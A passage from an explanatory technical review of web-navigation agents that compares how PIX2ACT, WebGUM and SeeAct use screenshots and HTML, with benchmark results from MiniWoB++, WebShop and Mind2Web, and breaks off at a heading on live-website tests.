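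CC-Net also had to learn to interpret pixels from scratch, using only its demonstrations and rewards. The 75% drop might therefore reflect this lack of earlier training more than a lack of information in the pixels. PIX2ACT is a good test of this idea because it learns from demonstrations by the same people but starts from a model that can already read.

### Everything goes into the picture

That model is Pix2Struct, which Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Pix2Struct*, trained to turn images into text. PIX2ACT uses the smaller version, with 282 million parameters. One half of the network encodes the image and the other half writes the output. It has no separate channel for text input, so anything the agent needs to know must appear in the image. Each step goes as follows:

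1. Selenium, the browser-control library that WebAgent also uses, takes a screenshot.
2. The system draws the instruction across the top, unless the page already displays it, as MiniWoB++ pages do.
3. It draws the mouse pointer, because Selenium's screenshots omit it.
4. It adds a mark that shows whether the mouse button is down, which the agent needs to know in the middle of a drag.
5. The model reads the picture and writes one action, which the browser carries out.

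On MiniWoB++, the task T appears in the screenshot sₜ and the model receives no list of past actions, so the formula for a web agent's choice reduces to aₜ = π(sₜ). Shaw and colleagues tried adding earlier screenshots and saw no significant gain.

An agent without a memory can easily get stuck. If it clicks on something that doesn't respond, the next screenshot is identical, so the model makes the same choice again. A simple rule outside the model tracks which actions the agent has tried on each screen and chooses the most probable one it hasn't tried. On WebShop, the system also draws the last five actions onto the screenshot.

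Pix2Struct keeps a picture's proportions and scales it so that as many patches as possible fit within a limit. Many other image models resize every picture to one fixed shape before dividing it into patches, which distorts the text on a tall page. PIX2ACT's limit on MiniWoB++ is 512 patches, so a page of 160 by 210 pixels becomes a grid of 19 by 25 patches, each covering about 8 by 8 pixels.

### A drag written as text

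The model writes its actions as short pieces of text. It names a point by its bin in the 32-by-32 grid. Suppose the instruction is to drag a box from the point (52, 121) to the point (110, 160). Dividing by the size of a bin (5 by about 6.6 pixels) and rounding down gives column 10, row 18 for the start and column 22, row 24 for the end. The agent's two actions would look something like this:

```
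begin_drag 10 18
end_drag 22 24
```

If the pointer goes to the middle of each bin, it releases the box at about (112, 161), a few pixels from the target. The error is at most half a bin, or 2.5 pixels horizontally and 3.3 vertically. This is evidently accurate enough for the practice tasks, because the final agent scored 96 out of 100 on each of two tasks that require a click at a particular location, marking the midpoint between two points and bisecting an angle.

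The other actions are clicking, scrolling and pressing keys, with or without a modifier such as Shift. CC-Net received a list of the strings to type for each task, and its score fell by about 10% without that list.

### Learning to read by predicting HTML

Lee and colleagues trained Pix2Struct on 80 million screenshots of web pages. For each screenshot, the model had to write a simplified version of the page's HTML, a task they call screenshot parsing. The simplified version leaves out anything invisible, along with the tags, styles and link addresses. It keeps the text, the file names and alt text of images, and the way these are nested. A whole page would usually be too long to write out, so they selected the largest section that would fit and drew a box around it on the screenshot. They then covered half of the text in that section, and the model had to write out the entire section, including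 the covered words.

They illustrate what this teaches with a toy page about programming languages. If the word "C++" is visible, the model only has to read it. If a mask covers the word "Python", the model has to infer it from the surrounding text and images. If an image has the alt text "C++", the model has to produce a description that doesn't appear on the page, which is more like captioning.

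Training worked better when Lee and colleagues first had the model copy out passages from books, rendered in random fonts and colours. They tested each part of the training method on a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, keeping the total number of training steps the same.

| Pre-training | Score on document questions |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 67.8 |
| Without the reading warm-up | 56.2 |
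| Without covering any text | 55.7 |
| Reading warm-up only | 12.2 |

The last row suggests that recognising letters is only a small part of the skill. A model also has to learn how a page's text, pictures and layout relate to one another, and the HTML provides many examples.

The model learns to predict HTML during pre-training, but further training replaces that output with actions, and PIX2ACT doesn't read or write any HTML when it operates a page. Later summaries sometimes blur this distinction. Zheng and colleagues write that PIX2ACT uses Pix2Struct to parse screenshots into simplified HTML in order to complete tasks, which makes it sound as if the agent works from a reconstruction of each page's code. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) correctly describe the agent as relying solely on screenshots.

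### Copying people takes the agent two thirds of the way

Shaw and colleagues began training PIX2ACT with behavioural cloning on the demonstrations collected for CC-Net. These came from a different browser setup, so the researchers had to convert every recorded movement and key press into one of PIX2ACT's actions. The conversion worked reasonably well for 59 of the 104 tasks. It did not work well for the task of typing a name into a box and pressing Submit, because the people in the recordings had often dragged the name from the instruction into the box, which Selenium couldn't reproduce. If the tasks outside those 59 count as failures, PIX2ACT's final success rate is 55.8% over 100 tasks, according to *CAAP* (2024).

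The 59 tasks came with about 1.3 million demonstrations. The researchers discarded the 6% with low rewards, converted 81% of the rest, and set aside a tenth of those for checking progress. That left roughly 890,000 demonstrations, averaging about three steps each.

The cloned agent averaged 66.5 out of 100. CC-Net averaged only 38.7 on the same tasks when trained by cloning alone, even though it had the DOM as well as the screenshot.

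At this stage, the agent's scores varied widely between tasks of similar difficulty. It scored 100 at dragging a box, 12 at dismissing a dialog and 0 at selecting an option from a list. Flaws in the converted data may be partly responsible. Fonts, sizes and positions in the recorded screenshots differ slightly from those in the browser used to test the agent, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that converting the actions may have introduced noise.

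*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later beat the cloned agent's score with another screenshot-only model and about 0.3% as much training data. The model had first been taught to locate elements on a screen.

### Tree search supplies better examples

The next stage improves the agent by letting it practise. Shaw and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores the consequences of several possible actions before choosing one. Before each move, the search runs 16 rounds. Every round starts from the current page s and follows a path of actions, choosing at each page the action a with the highest value of

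Q(s, a) + 0.1 × p(a | s) × √N(s) ÷ (1 + n(s, a))

Q is the average reward the search has found after taking that action, and p is the probability the agent assigns to the action. N is the number of visits to the page, and n is the number of times the search has chosen the action there. The second term is a bonus for actions that have a high p or that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the search has visited a page with checkboxes nine times. The agent gives pressing Submit a probability of 0.6, and the search has already tried it five times, so its bonus is 0.1 × 0.6 × 3 ÷ 6 = 0.03. Ticking another box has a probability of 0.1, but the search hasn't tried it, so its bonus is also 0.1 × 0.1 × 3 ÷ 1 = 0.03. Because the bonuses are equal, the choice depends on Q. If pressing Submit has failed every time, the search will probably tick the box.

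A round ends when it reaches a page that the search hasn't seen before. To estimate how promising the new page is, the system lets the agent continue from there for up to 20 steps and observes the reward. It also gives a 10% weight to the prediction of a second model, which learned to estimate future rewards from the human demonstrations. After 16 rounds, the system takes the action that the search chose most often and starts again on the next page. Each step reduces the reward by a thirtieth of a point, so shorter solutions score higher.

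On 12 difficult tasks, the cloned agent scored 28.8 alone and 78.3 with the search. It still scored 74.2 when the search ran without the second model, so most of the gain came from playing episodes through to the end.

Running a search before every click would be slow and would need access to rewards while the agent was in use. The researchers therefore kept the successful episodes and trained the agent to imitate them, as it had imitated people. The improved agent then guided a better search, which produced the examples for a second round. The two rounds generated 826,000 episodes.

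| Average score on 59 tasks | After cloning | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acting alone | 66.5 | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| Same agent with tree search | 91.7 | 98.4 | – |

The scores for dismissing a dialog and selecting an option both rose to 100. This fits the suspicion about the converted data, because the search episodes came from the same browser setup as the test. But on a version of the checkbox task in which the labels only resemble the words in the instruction, the score fell from 91 to 61 after the extra training.

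### Why this is hard to repeat on a real website

To compare two actions, a search has to try one, return to the same page and try the other. This is easy in MiniWoB++, where the same random seed always generates the same page and the same actions always have the same effects. On a live site, the first attempt may change something. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) describes an agent that returns to an earlier page by starting over and repeating its actions, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any typed text. This adds a good deal of time. *WebOperator* (2025) reduces the risk by repeating the actions in a second tab and checking that the pages match before it commits to the result. Neither method can undo actions such as sending an email or booking a flight.

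The search also needs a reward to identify the right path. MiniWoB++ scores every attempt automatically and has almost unlimited task variations to practise on. Real websites do neither, as Gur and colleagues found when they trained WebAgent. Shaw and colleagues suggest that other models could generate the instructions and estimate whether the agent had succeeded, but they didn't test this.

Almost 30 of PIX2ACT's 96 points came from this kind of practice. The cloned agent's score of 66.5 is probably a better guide to how well the method would do on sites where it can only learn from demonstrations.

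### Above the human average

The crowdworkers who recorded the demonstrations averaged 94.3 on the 59 tasks, so PIX2ACT beat them by about two points. Its score barely changed with the task variants that came up in the test, as three evaluations with different random seeds gave 96.2, 96.4 and 96.1. PIX2ACT scored below the human average on only seven tasks. The largest gap was in choosing a date from a calendar, where it scored 79 and people scored 97. It was also 12 points behind at counting shapes.

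PIX2ACT's better-than-human score means less than it might seem to. Most of these tasks are trivial for someone who is paying attention, so the human score largely reflects slips. For example, people failed 17% of their attempts to click on a named type of control. The conditions also differed slightly, because people worked in real time, while PIX2ACT acted on still screenshots and did five of the tasks without animation.

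CC-Net, a more informative comparison, averaged 96.3 on the same tasks using both the DOM and the screenshot, about the same as PIX2ACT with the screenshot alone. An agent can therefore score near the top of the scale on these pages without the DOM.

Shaw and colleagues also report that PIX2ACT scored nearly four times as high as the best earlier pixel-only agent, which was CC-Net without its DOM. That ratio is partly an estimate, because the CC-Net paper gives only the overall drop of 75% and no scores for individual tasks. Shaw and colleagues assumed that the drop was equally large on their 59 tasks, which puts the image-only CC-Net at about 24. It may have done better on this selection, which leaves out scrolling and most copying of text. Even if its true score were twice that estimate, PIX2ACT would still lead by almost 50 points.

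### How much the pre-training contributes

To find the source of this lead, Shaw and colleagues trained the same network by behavioral cloning from random weights, without pretraining it on screenshot parsing. Its score fell from 66.5 to 17.1 on MiniWoB++ and from 46.7 to 1.1 on WebShop.

This makes CC-Net's 75% drop much less convincing as evidence that agents need the DOM. A network that hasn't learned to read does badly from pixels, even with hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, and the same network does far better once it has. CC-Net and PIX2ACT differ in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of CC-Net's loss pre-training would have recovered. It also compares screenshot parsing only with no pre-training, so another kind of pre-training on images might have provided part of the benefit. Practice with plain text probably wouldn't be enough, though, given the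 poor result of the reading warm-up on document questions.

Shaw and colleagues also tested whether the agent could transfer its skills to new tasks. They held out nine tasks and trained the agent on the other fifty by behavioral cloning.

| Average score on the nine tasks | Tasks in the training data | Tasks held out |
|---|---|---|
| With pre-training | 65.5 | 28.3 |
| Without pre-training | 11.0 | 7.6 |

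With pre-training, the agent kept a little over two fifths of its score on tasks it had never practised. But the researchers chose held-out tasks whose actions and elements also occur in the training tasks, and several closely resemble tasks in that set. For instance, the agent had to find a link across several tabs after training on easier versions of the same exercise. Losing more than half its score despite this overlap suggests that the agent had learned a good deal about particular tasks and less about using interfaces in general.

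### WebShop is much harder for it

WebShop pages contain far more text than the MiniWoB++ practice pages, and PIX2ACT had much less training data for them. Shaw and colleagues started with the agent they had already trained on MiniWoB++ and trained it further on 1,012 human demonstrations. They gave it larger screenshots of 800 by 600 pixels and raised the limit on image patches to 4,096.

The original demonstrations consisted of commands such as clicking on a named item, so the researchers used the HTML to find the centre of each item and turned the command into a click at that point. If the item was off the screen, they inserted scrolling first. Although they used HTML to prepare the demonstrations, the agent itself saw only screenshots. They didn't try tree search here.

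PIX2ACT earned a task score of 46.7, barely above the 45.6 earned by a fixed rule that buys the first search result. Without training on MiniWoB++ first, it scored 4 points lower, which would put it below the rule. Human experts and WebGUM, which reads the HTML, both did better than PIX2ACT.

The missing HTML is only one possible reason PIX2ACT trails WebGUM. PIX2ACT has to click on the search box, type a query and press Enter, whereas WebGUM can search with a single command. WebGUM also builds on a much larger language model that had already learned to follow instructions. Shaw and colleagues expect that pixel-based models of a similar scale could narrow the gap.

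The same approach also did worse than text-only models on real websites. In *WebLINX*, Lù, Kasner and Reddy (2024) trained a larger, 1.3-billion-parameter Pix2Struct model on recorded sessions. On unfamiliar sites and situations, it scored 16.9, while the best text-only models scored about 25.

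## WebGUM reads the HTML and the screenshot together

WebGUM receives both a page's HTML and its screenshot, whereas WebAgent looks for its target in the HTML and PIX2ACT looks for it in the screenshot. WebGUM acts by naming an element from the HTML. Furuta and colleagues trained it with and without screenshots, so their paper directly tests what screenshots add to an agent that already has the HTML. On MiniWoB++, a benchmark of small practice pages, WebGUM succeeded 94.2% of the time with screenshots and 88.7% without them. All of the paper's evidence about vision comes from this benchmark, since the WebShop results used text alone and the Mind2Web results apparently did too.

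### The case for giving an agent both

Furuta and colleagues hypothesized that an agent needs some spatial understanding of a page. The public collection of 12,000 human demonstrations for MiniWoB++ records the DOM but no screenshots, which they thought might limit how well a model learns where things are.

The two inputs can complement each other. A screenshot shows directly when a pop-up covers part of the page, while the HTML supplies the reference numbers the agent needs to act on elements.

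Furuta and colleagues also wanted to build on existing models. WebGUM therefore treats web navigation as a form of visual question answering, in which the model takes in text and images and produces text. General-purpose models already work this way, so the agent can start with what they have learned. Many earlier agents instead used networks designed for the tree structure of the DOM and learned everything from scratch. Others, such as CC-Net, chose from a fixed set of outputs.

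### 392 visual tokens beside the HTML

WebGUM joins two networks. Flan-T5, a language model with 3 billion parameters that Google had fine-tuned to follow written instructions, handles the text. A vision transformer with 86 million parameters handles the screenshots. Each step goes as follows:

1. The system crops the strip that displays the instruction from the screenshot, which leaves a square of 160 by 160 pixels, and pads it with white to 224 by 224.
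2. The vision transformer cuts the square into 14 by 14 patches and produces one token for each.
3. It does the same for the previous screenshot, which gives 14 × 14 × 2 = 392 visual tokens.
4. These tokens enter Flan-T5's encoder along with the HTML, the instruction and the list of past actions.
5. Flan-T5's decoder writes an action.

A patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, so the page itself fills only 10 by 10 patches, and almost half of the visual tokens represent white padding. The patches are also coarse, each covering about four times the area of PIX2ACT's on the same pages. This coarseness probably matters less for WebGUM, because it can get the words from the HTML instead of the picture.

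WebGUM uses one token for each patch of a screenshot to preserve local detail, whereas some image models condense the whole picture into a single token. It also takes the previous screenshot as input so that it can follow changes on the page. A smaller version of WebGUM scored 66.1% with both features, 64.2% without the separate patch tokens and 64.0% without the previous screenshot. These results are weak evidence for either choice because the gaps are small and Furuta and colleagues trained each model only once, since training took so much computation.

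Replacing WebGUM's vision transformer with others pre-trained on different images or by different methods made little difference. All the alternatives were pre-trained, so this is consistent with PIX2ACT losing most of its ability without pre-training. PIX2ACT also had to read everything from pixels, while WebGUM also had the HTML.

The choice of language model had a much larger effect. Furuta and colleagues trained an ordinary T5 and a Flan-T5 of the same size on 347,000 demonstrations, using only the HTML of each page. The ordinary T5 reached 49.8% and Flan-T5 reached 75.5%. The researchers credit Flan-T5's earlier training on instructions, since operating a website largely means following instructions. They also tried Flan-PaLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads its input strictly from left to right, and it scored 72.8%. Flan-T5's encoder lets each token draw on the text before and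 after it, which they think suits the nested structure of HTML.

### One step of forwarding an email

The paper's main example is an instruction to find Gisele's email and forward it to Siana. The agent has to open the email, choose to forward it, enter the recipient and send it. Suppose it has completed the first two of these actions. With simplified, made-up HTML, its input would look roughly like this:

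```
screenshots   before: Gisele's email, open
              now:    a forwarding form with an empty recipient box
instruction   Find Gisele's email and forward it to Siana, please.
history       two clicks
HTML          <label ref="58">to:</label>
              <input ref="59" type="text" value="">
```

The decoder then writes the action, which Furuta and colleagues print in this form:

```
{'action': 'type', 'ref': '59', 'text': 'Siana'}
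```

The browser finds element 59 and types the name into it. Both inputs show that the recipient box is empty, but only the HTML contains the number 59.

WebGUM completed this task every time, with or without screenshots. The main difficulty is the language. The Farama Foundation's *email-inbox-forward-nl*, the documentation for the task, describes 30 templates for the instruction. Some name the recipient first and others the sender, so the model has to work out which person is the sender and which is the recipient.

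WebGUM can only click an element or type into one, which limits the tasks it can attempt. Furuta and colleagues tested it on 56 tasks used to evaluate WebN-T5, an earlier model that reads only HTML. They don't include dragging, bisecting an angle or finding the midpoint between two points, which are some of the tasks where a screenshot seems most useful.

### Agents without sight supplied the training data

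WebGUM learned by behavioural cloning. Furuta and colleagues needed demonstrations with screenshots, and they had other agents generate them in stages:

1. WebN-T5 attempted each of the 56 tasks 100 times. About half of the attempts succeeded, which gave 2,800 demonstrations.
2. Furuta and colleagues trained a Flan-T5 on these and had it attempt each task 10,000 times. They kept only the successes, and the collection grew to 347,000.
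3. For tasks on which the trained model did badly, such as entering a time, they collected another 54,000 demonstrations from Synapse. This agent steers a general language model with worked examples in its prompt.

Furuta and colleagues also wrote a script for booking flights, a task WebN-T5 had never managed. The total came to 401,000 demonstrations. They note that the demonstrations take the shortest route to the goal, whereas people sometimes hesitated and clicked the same checkbox several times.

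The first 347,000 demonstrations, which Gur and colleagues also used for HTML-T5, include few examples of the hardest tasks. A task about acting on social media posts has 95, and three tasks have none. Adding 54,000 demonstrations from Synapse to fill such gaps raised the HTML-only version of WebGUM from 75.5% to 88.7%. This was more than twice the gain from then adding screenshots.

The agents that produced these demonstrations chose their actions from text, and the system saved a screenshot at each step. WebGUM therefore had to learn to use screenshots from examples that had been completed without them. A screenshot could still help if it made the right answer easier to recognise, but these agents would not have produced successful demonstrations of any task that required seeing the page.

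### Three tasks account for most of the gain

Furuta and colleagues ran 100 attempts per task, or 5,600 for each version of WebGUM. The difference of 5.5 percentage points is too large to come from luck in the test attempts, though luck in training could still have affected it. It is also very unevenly distributed. Both versions succeeded every time on 31 of the 56 tasks, so screenshots had no room to help there. The largest changes were these:

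| Task | HTML only | With screenshots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting shades of a colour | 5% | 100% | +95 |
| Choosing from a drop-down list | 24% | 100% | +76 |
| Booking a flight | 48% | 98% | +50 |
| Clicking a shape | 72% | 94% | +22 |
| Acting on all matching social media posts | 31% | 52% | +21 |
| Acting on some matching social media posts | 89% | 73% | −16 |

The first three tasks contribute about 72% of the net gain. Across the other 53 tasks, screenshots added an average of only 1.6 points.

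Furuta and colleagues explain the gains in two ways. They argue that screenshots help with multi-step tasks in which the page keeps changing, such as booking a flight. They also argue that screenshots help when a task depends on a visual concept or on the page as a whole, such as clicking a shape or playing noughts and crosses. The gain on noughts and crosses was only 6 points, which could easily be chance with 100 attempts.

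Clicking a shape fits the explanation well, and so does the colour task, in which the agent has to select every shade of a colour such as blue and press Submit, according to Farama Foundation's *click-shades*. The HTML evidently contains the answer, because Synapse also solved this task every time from text alone. But a screenshot displays the colours directly, which may have made the task much easier to learn.

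The drop-down list is harder to explain. The task is to choose an item from a list, according to OpenDILab's *Environments List*, and the demonstrations take two steps. The options are written in the code, while a closed list normally hides most of them on the screen. Synapse solved this task every time too. An unlucky training run for the HTML-only version might explain the result better than any advantage from seeing the screen, and a second run would have helped to settle it. Some of the overall gain doesn't depend on what the screenshots show, since the model with screenshots still scored 90.9% when Furuta and colleagues gave it blank images.

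Booking a flight takes about nine steps in the demonstrations, and the page changes along the way. The version with screenshots receives images of both the previous and current pages, whereas the HTML covers only the current page. Part of the 50-point gain may therefore come from having information about the previous page, which its HTML could also have provided. On the smaller version of WebGUM, the earlier screenshot accounted for 2.1 of the 8.9 points that images added, so this extra memory is probably the smaller part of the benefit overall, though that average may not hold for a task this long.

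The social media results also call for caution. The two tasks are similar, and Farama Foundation's *Environments List* distinguishes them only by whether the agent must act on all the matching posts or some of them. Yet screenshots raised success on one by 21 points and lowered it on the other by 16. The paper's introduction mentions the gain but not the loss. Both tasks had few demonstrations in the main collection (95 and 319), so the scores may have depended heavily on chance variation between training runs.

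WebGUM with screenshots often failed for reasons other than misreading the screen. Furuta and colleagues show it repeating wrong answers in a number-guessing game, a mistake it would need a better memory to avoid. It also pressed the share button on posts by the wrong person, and they suspect that the repetitive layout confused it. When it miscounted small items on the screen, they blamed the vague word "small" in the instruction.

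### Unfamiliar tasks and altered HTML

Furuta and colleagues also tested WebGUM on six new tasks, each combining two or three simple ones. The agent might have to click a link and then a button, following an instruction that joined the two original ones. WebGUM scored 74.2% without screenshots and 78.5% with them.

This gain is about as large as the one on the original tasks but more evenly spread. Screenshots raised success on five of the six combinations, by 2 to 7 points, and left the sixth unchanged. Both versions had completed the simple tasks every time when given them separately, and clicking links and buttons doesn't involve any special visual concept, so the screenshots may have just helped the model find its way around an unfamiliar page. Success on the hardest combination, a button followed by checkboxes, stayed low, rising only from 21% to 27%.

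The benefit was much larger when Furuta and colleagues altered the HTML at test time. In two of the tests, they added irrelevant code at the top or bottom of the page. In the third, they gave every element extra attributes with its position. The Submit button from the form in the first section would change from `<button ref="4">` to something like this:

```
<button ref="4" left="10" top="90" right="74" bottom="110">
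```

| HTML at test time | HTML only | With screenshots | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.7% | 94.2% | 5.5 |
| Extra code at the top | 53.6% | 71.8% | 18.2 |
| Extra code at the bottom | 48.0% | 64.7% | 16.7 |
| Positions added to every element | 39.8% | 62.6% | 22.8 |

These are the paper's best results for using both inputs. They suggest that a screenshot is most useful as a second source when the HTML becomes unreliable. This is a concern on the web because, as Furuta and colleagues point out, sites change their code when they are redesigned, and rules for cleaning HTML may not anticipate every change.

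However, the test favors the screenshots. Furuta and colleagues describe the alterations as changes to the HTML that the model receives, which would leave the screenshot unchanged. On a live site, a new banner or menu would usually appear in both the HTML and the screenshot. The position attributes are more realistic, because a developer can add attributes without changing what visitors see.

Surprisingly, the added positions hurt performance the most, even though they state some of the spatial information that the screenshots are supposed to provide. But WebGUM wasn't trained on such attributes, and they made its input longer, so the result doesn't show that positions are useless as text. A model trained with them might have learned to use them, which would have been an interesting alternative to screenshots. Even with screenshots, WebGUM's success rate fell by between 22 and 32 points,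 so it was not robust in absolute terms.

### WebShop and Mind2Web without pictures

On WebShop, the simulated shop, WebGUM bought exactly what the customer wanted 45.0% of the time and earned a task score of 67.5. Furuta and colleagues gave the model only text because, according to the paper's appendix, WebShop had no interface for obtaining screenshots of its pages. They present the benchmark as a test of multi-step reasoning, separate from visual perception.

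The researchers trained WebGUM on 840 human demonstrations and tested it on 500 instructions. It did slightly better than ReAct, a method that prompts a 540-billion-parameter language model to reason before it acts, which had a success rate of 40.0% and a score of 66.6. WebN-T5, which has about as many parameters as WebGUM, had a success rate of 29.8%. This is good evidence for Flan-T5 as a starting point. But WebGUM had only text here, so its lead over PIX2ACT on this benchmark isn't evidence that combining text and pixels helps.

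WebShop supplies some visual information as numerical features computed from each product's photograph, but WebGUM didn't use them. Some of WebShop's original baseline models did, and they succeeded only about 29% of the time. Those models were much smaller than WebGUM, so their scores are also weak evidence against using pictures.

Furuta and colleagues took a WebGUM model trained on the 401,000 demonstrations and trained it further on demonstrations from Mind2Web, the benchmark of recorded tasks on real sites. They list the model's inputs as the 50 most relevant HTML snippets, the instruction and the action history. They don't mention an image, and the examples they print contain only text. They also don't compare performance with and without screenshots, so even if the model did receive images, these results don't show how much they helped.

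WebGUM chose the right element and operation in 53.7% of steps on new tasks, 41.6% on new websites and 41.4% in new subject areas. It scored 1.7 to 2.7 points higher than a Flan-T5 of the same size that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned on Mind2Web alone. Furuta and colleagues conclude that training on MiniWoB++ carries over to real sites. The improvement is consistent but small, and WebGUM completed only 8.5% of whole tasks on familiar websites. HTML-T5, the text-only model from WebAgent, had a higher step success rate in all three categories, by 1.3 points on new websites and 6.9 in new subject areas.

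## SeeAct plans from the screenshot and acts through the HTML

In SeeAct, GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, looks at the screenshot and describes the next action in words. A second stage uses the page's HTML to find the element the description refers to. Zheng and colleagues tested this design on real websites, whereas all the evidence on WebGUM's use of screenshots comes from small practice pages. SeeAct completed 37.8% of its tasks on live sites, and 51.1% when people carried out the actions it described, so some of its failures happened after it had worked out what to do.

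### Planning in words

GPT-4V works from written instructions, without training on recorded demonstrations. At each step it receives the task, a list of its earlier actions and the screenshot, but none of the HTML. Its instructions are to imitate a person browsing the web and to reason in a fixed order. It identifies the page, reviews the purpose of its earlier actions, checks the screenshot to see what is already filled in or selected, and then describes a single action. The action can be a click, typing or a choice from a list.

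Checking the screenshot matters because the list of earlier actions can be incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, the website had set a drop-off date automatically, and the list omitted the agent's click on a "No" button because the button's code contained no text. GPT-4V recognized both from the screenshot and chose the right next step.

A large general-purpose model also has knowledge that a task may require. When a flight search involved Los Cabos, GPT-4V supplied the airport code, SJD. Zheng and colleagues argue that smaller models usually start with less of this knowledge and may lose some of it during fine-tuning.

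GPT-4V also does most of the grounding, which turns its description into an element, an operation and a value. It does this in a second turn of the same conversation, so it can use the screenshot again. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of identifying the element.

### Three ways to find the "Find Your Truck" button

The main example in the SeeAct paper is a request to rent a truck at the lowest rate. The agent has reached a form on a car rental site and needs to start the search, so GPT-4V writes that the next action is to click the "Find Your Truck" button.

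With element attributes, the prompt asks GPT-4V to copy the button's text exactly and to classify it as a button, text box, select box or link. The answer would look roughly like this:

```
ELEMENT: The "Find Your Truck" button at the bottom of the form
ELEMENT TYPE: BUTTON
ELEMENT TEXT: Find Your Truck
ACTION: CLICK
VALUE: None
```

A program then searches the DOM for a button with that text. If exactly one button matches, the program selects it. If several match, GPT-4V has to choose between them. This works well for a button with a distinctive name, but badly for an icon without text or a text box whose label belongs to a neighbouring element.

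With textual choices, GPT-4V picks the button from a list. A small language model from Deng and colleagues' work on Mind2Web first ranks the page's elements by how likely they are to be needed and keeps the top 50. This ranker reads only text. SeeAct offers the 50 candidates in groups of 17, so there are three groups, the last with 16. With made-up neighbours, part of one group might look like this:

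```
A. <a> Locations </a>
B. <input pick-up date />
C. <button> Find Your Truck </button>
...
R. None of the other options match the correct element
```

GPT-4V answers with the letter C, the action CLICK and no value. Each option corresponds to a known element in the HTML, so the browser can click the chosen one without further search. GPT-4V can also choose none of the options, because the right element may be in another group or outside the top 50.

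Different elements can have the same code, which makes them impossible to tell apart in a text list. One page in the paper has three "Schedule" buttons with identical entries in the list, though a person could distinguish them by what is next to them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4V tends to pick the first option that seems to fit.

Image annotation is meant to solve this problem. The system draws a red box around each of the same 50 candidates on the screenshot, with a white number on a black background at the box's bottom left corner. If the box around "Find Your Truck" has the number 12, GPT-4V should answer 12, and if the button has no box, it should answer "NA". The method is similar to set-of-mark, which had worked well on photographs of objects and scenes. Annotation keeps the layout in view, so three "Schedule" buttons would have different numbers in different places.

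All three methods end in an action on an element and depend on the HTML. Even the numbered boxes come from a ranker that reads the HTML. So SeeAct, unlike PIX2ACT, isn't a vision-only agent, although it plans from the screenshot alone.

### Mind2Web with screenshots

To test this, Zheng and colleagues needed recorded tasks with both screenshots and HTML. Mind2Web's raw recordings included screenshots, but its standard version supplied only the HTML, so they paired each stored page with its screenshot and had people check that the page had rendered correctly and that the needed element was visible. The result, Multimodal Mind2Web, has 1,009 training tasks and three test sets: 177 new tasks on familiar websites, 142 tasks on new websites and 694 tasks in new subject areas. The dataset's Hugging Face download page, *Multimodal-Mind2Web*, lists 1,339, 1,019 and 4,060 steps for these test sets,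 respectively.

The checking made the test sets smaller. According to Hugging Face's *Update Multimodal-Mind2Web information*, the original Mind2Web had 177 tasks on new websites and 912 in new subject areas. The cleaned version is missing about a fifth of the first group and a quarter of the second. Removing pages with broken screenshots is reasonable, since they can't show how well an agent reads a page. But it also removes one of the practical difficulties of relying on screenshots.

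### Good plans, poor aim

Zheng and colleagues compared the grounding methods on 30 tasks from each test set. They also tested SeeAct with oracle grounding, where a person identifies the element from GPT-4V's description. The table gives the step success rates.

| Grounding method | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Numbered boxes | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
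| Textual choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Oracle (a person) | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Textual choices beat numbered boxes by 18 or 19 points in every column. Each column covers only about 200 steps, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The 2 to 5 point advantage of boxes over attributes could be chance. On the complete test sets, SeeAct with textual choices scored 40.2% for new tasks, 32.4% for new websites and 36.8% for new subject areas. The small samples were therefore representative for new tasks and websites, but somewhat too easy for new subject areas.

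The oracle doesn't correct bad plans. If GPT-4V describes the pick-up date when it should press "Find Your Truck", the person selects the date field and the step counts as a failure. The rows for textual choices and the oracle differ by 20 to 32 points, which is roughly what SeeAct lost by misidentifying elements it had described correctly. Zheng and colleagues call this estimate an approximation, and it may slightly overstate the quality of GPT-4V's plans, because a person can make sense of a vague description that no program could use.

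Even the oracle version missed nearly four steps in ten. Some of these misses were planning errors, and others were probably sensible actions that differed from the recorded ones.

The oracle scores are also almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar websites. A Flan-T5 fine-tuned on Mind2Web fell from 53.5% on new tasks to 41.1% on new websites and 38.9% in new subject areas. GPT-4V had no training on the benchmark's websites, so it had no advantage on the familiar ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that prompting a large model is better for an agent that must work on any website, while fine-tuning is still competitive for an agent that serves a single site. In their results on the complete test sets, the fine-tuned model beat SeeAct with textual choices by 13 points on familiar websites and 2 in new subject areas. The case for prompting therefore depends on either better grounding or the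 live test.

SeeAct's performance depended heavily on GPT-4V. With the same prompts and textual choices, Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 19.6% on new tasks and the much smaller open model LLaVA-1.5 scored 8.1%.

### Why the numbered boxes failed

The poor result for numbered boxes is surprising because they seem to combine the advantages of both inputs. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but the grounding had failed.

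In 54 of them, the element that GPT-4V described had no box or no label. The correct answer was "NA", but GPT-4V described the element as boxed and made up a number for it. In the other 46, GPT-4V recognised the boxed element but gave the wrong number, often the one on a neighbouring element. Web pages are dense, so a box's label may be closer to the next element than to its own.

Reading labels more accurately would fix the 46 mismatches but not the other 54 failed steps, because even a correct "NA" leaves the agent with nothing to click. In many of those 54, the text ranker had left the needed element out of its 50 candidates. The same omissions must also have caused some steps to fail with textual choices, so the list's large advantage probably comes mostly from GPT-4V not having to match tiny numbers to boxes.

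Changing the style or position of the labels didn't help. Zheng and colleagues tried numbers, single letters and pairs of letters, each at the bottom left and bottom centre of the box. Step success ranged from 17.2% to 24.3% and was highest with numbers at the bottom left, which they used in the main experiment.

In late 2023, GPT-4V couldn't reliably point at things on a crowded page, even with the page marked up for it. This was a weakness of one model, and it doesn't show that screenshots lack the information needed to point at things. PIX2ACT's accurate clicks on simple pages suggest that screenshots do contain it.

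### Ninety tasks on live websites

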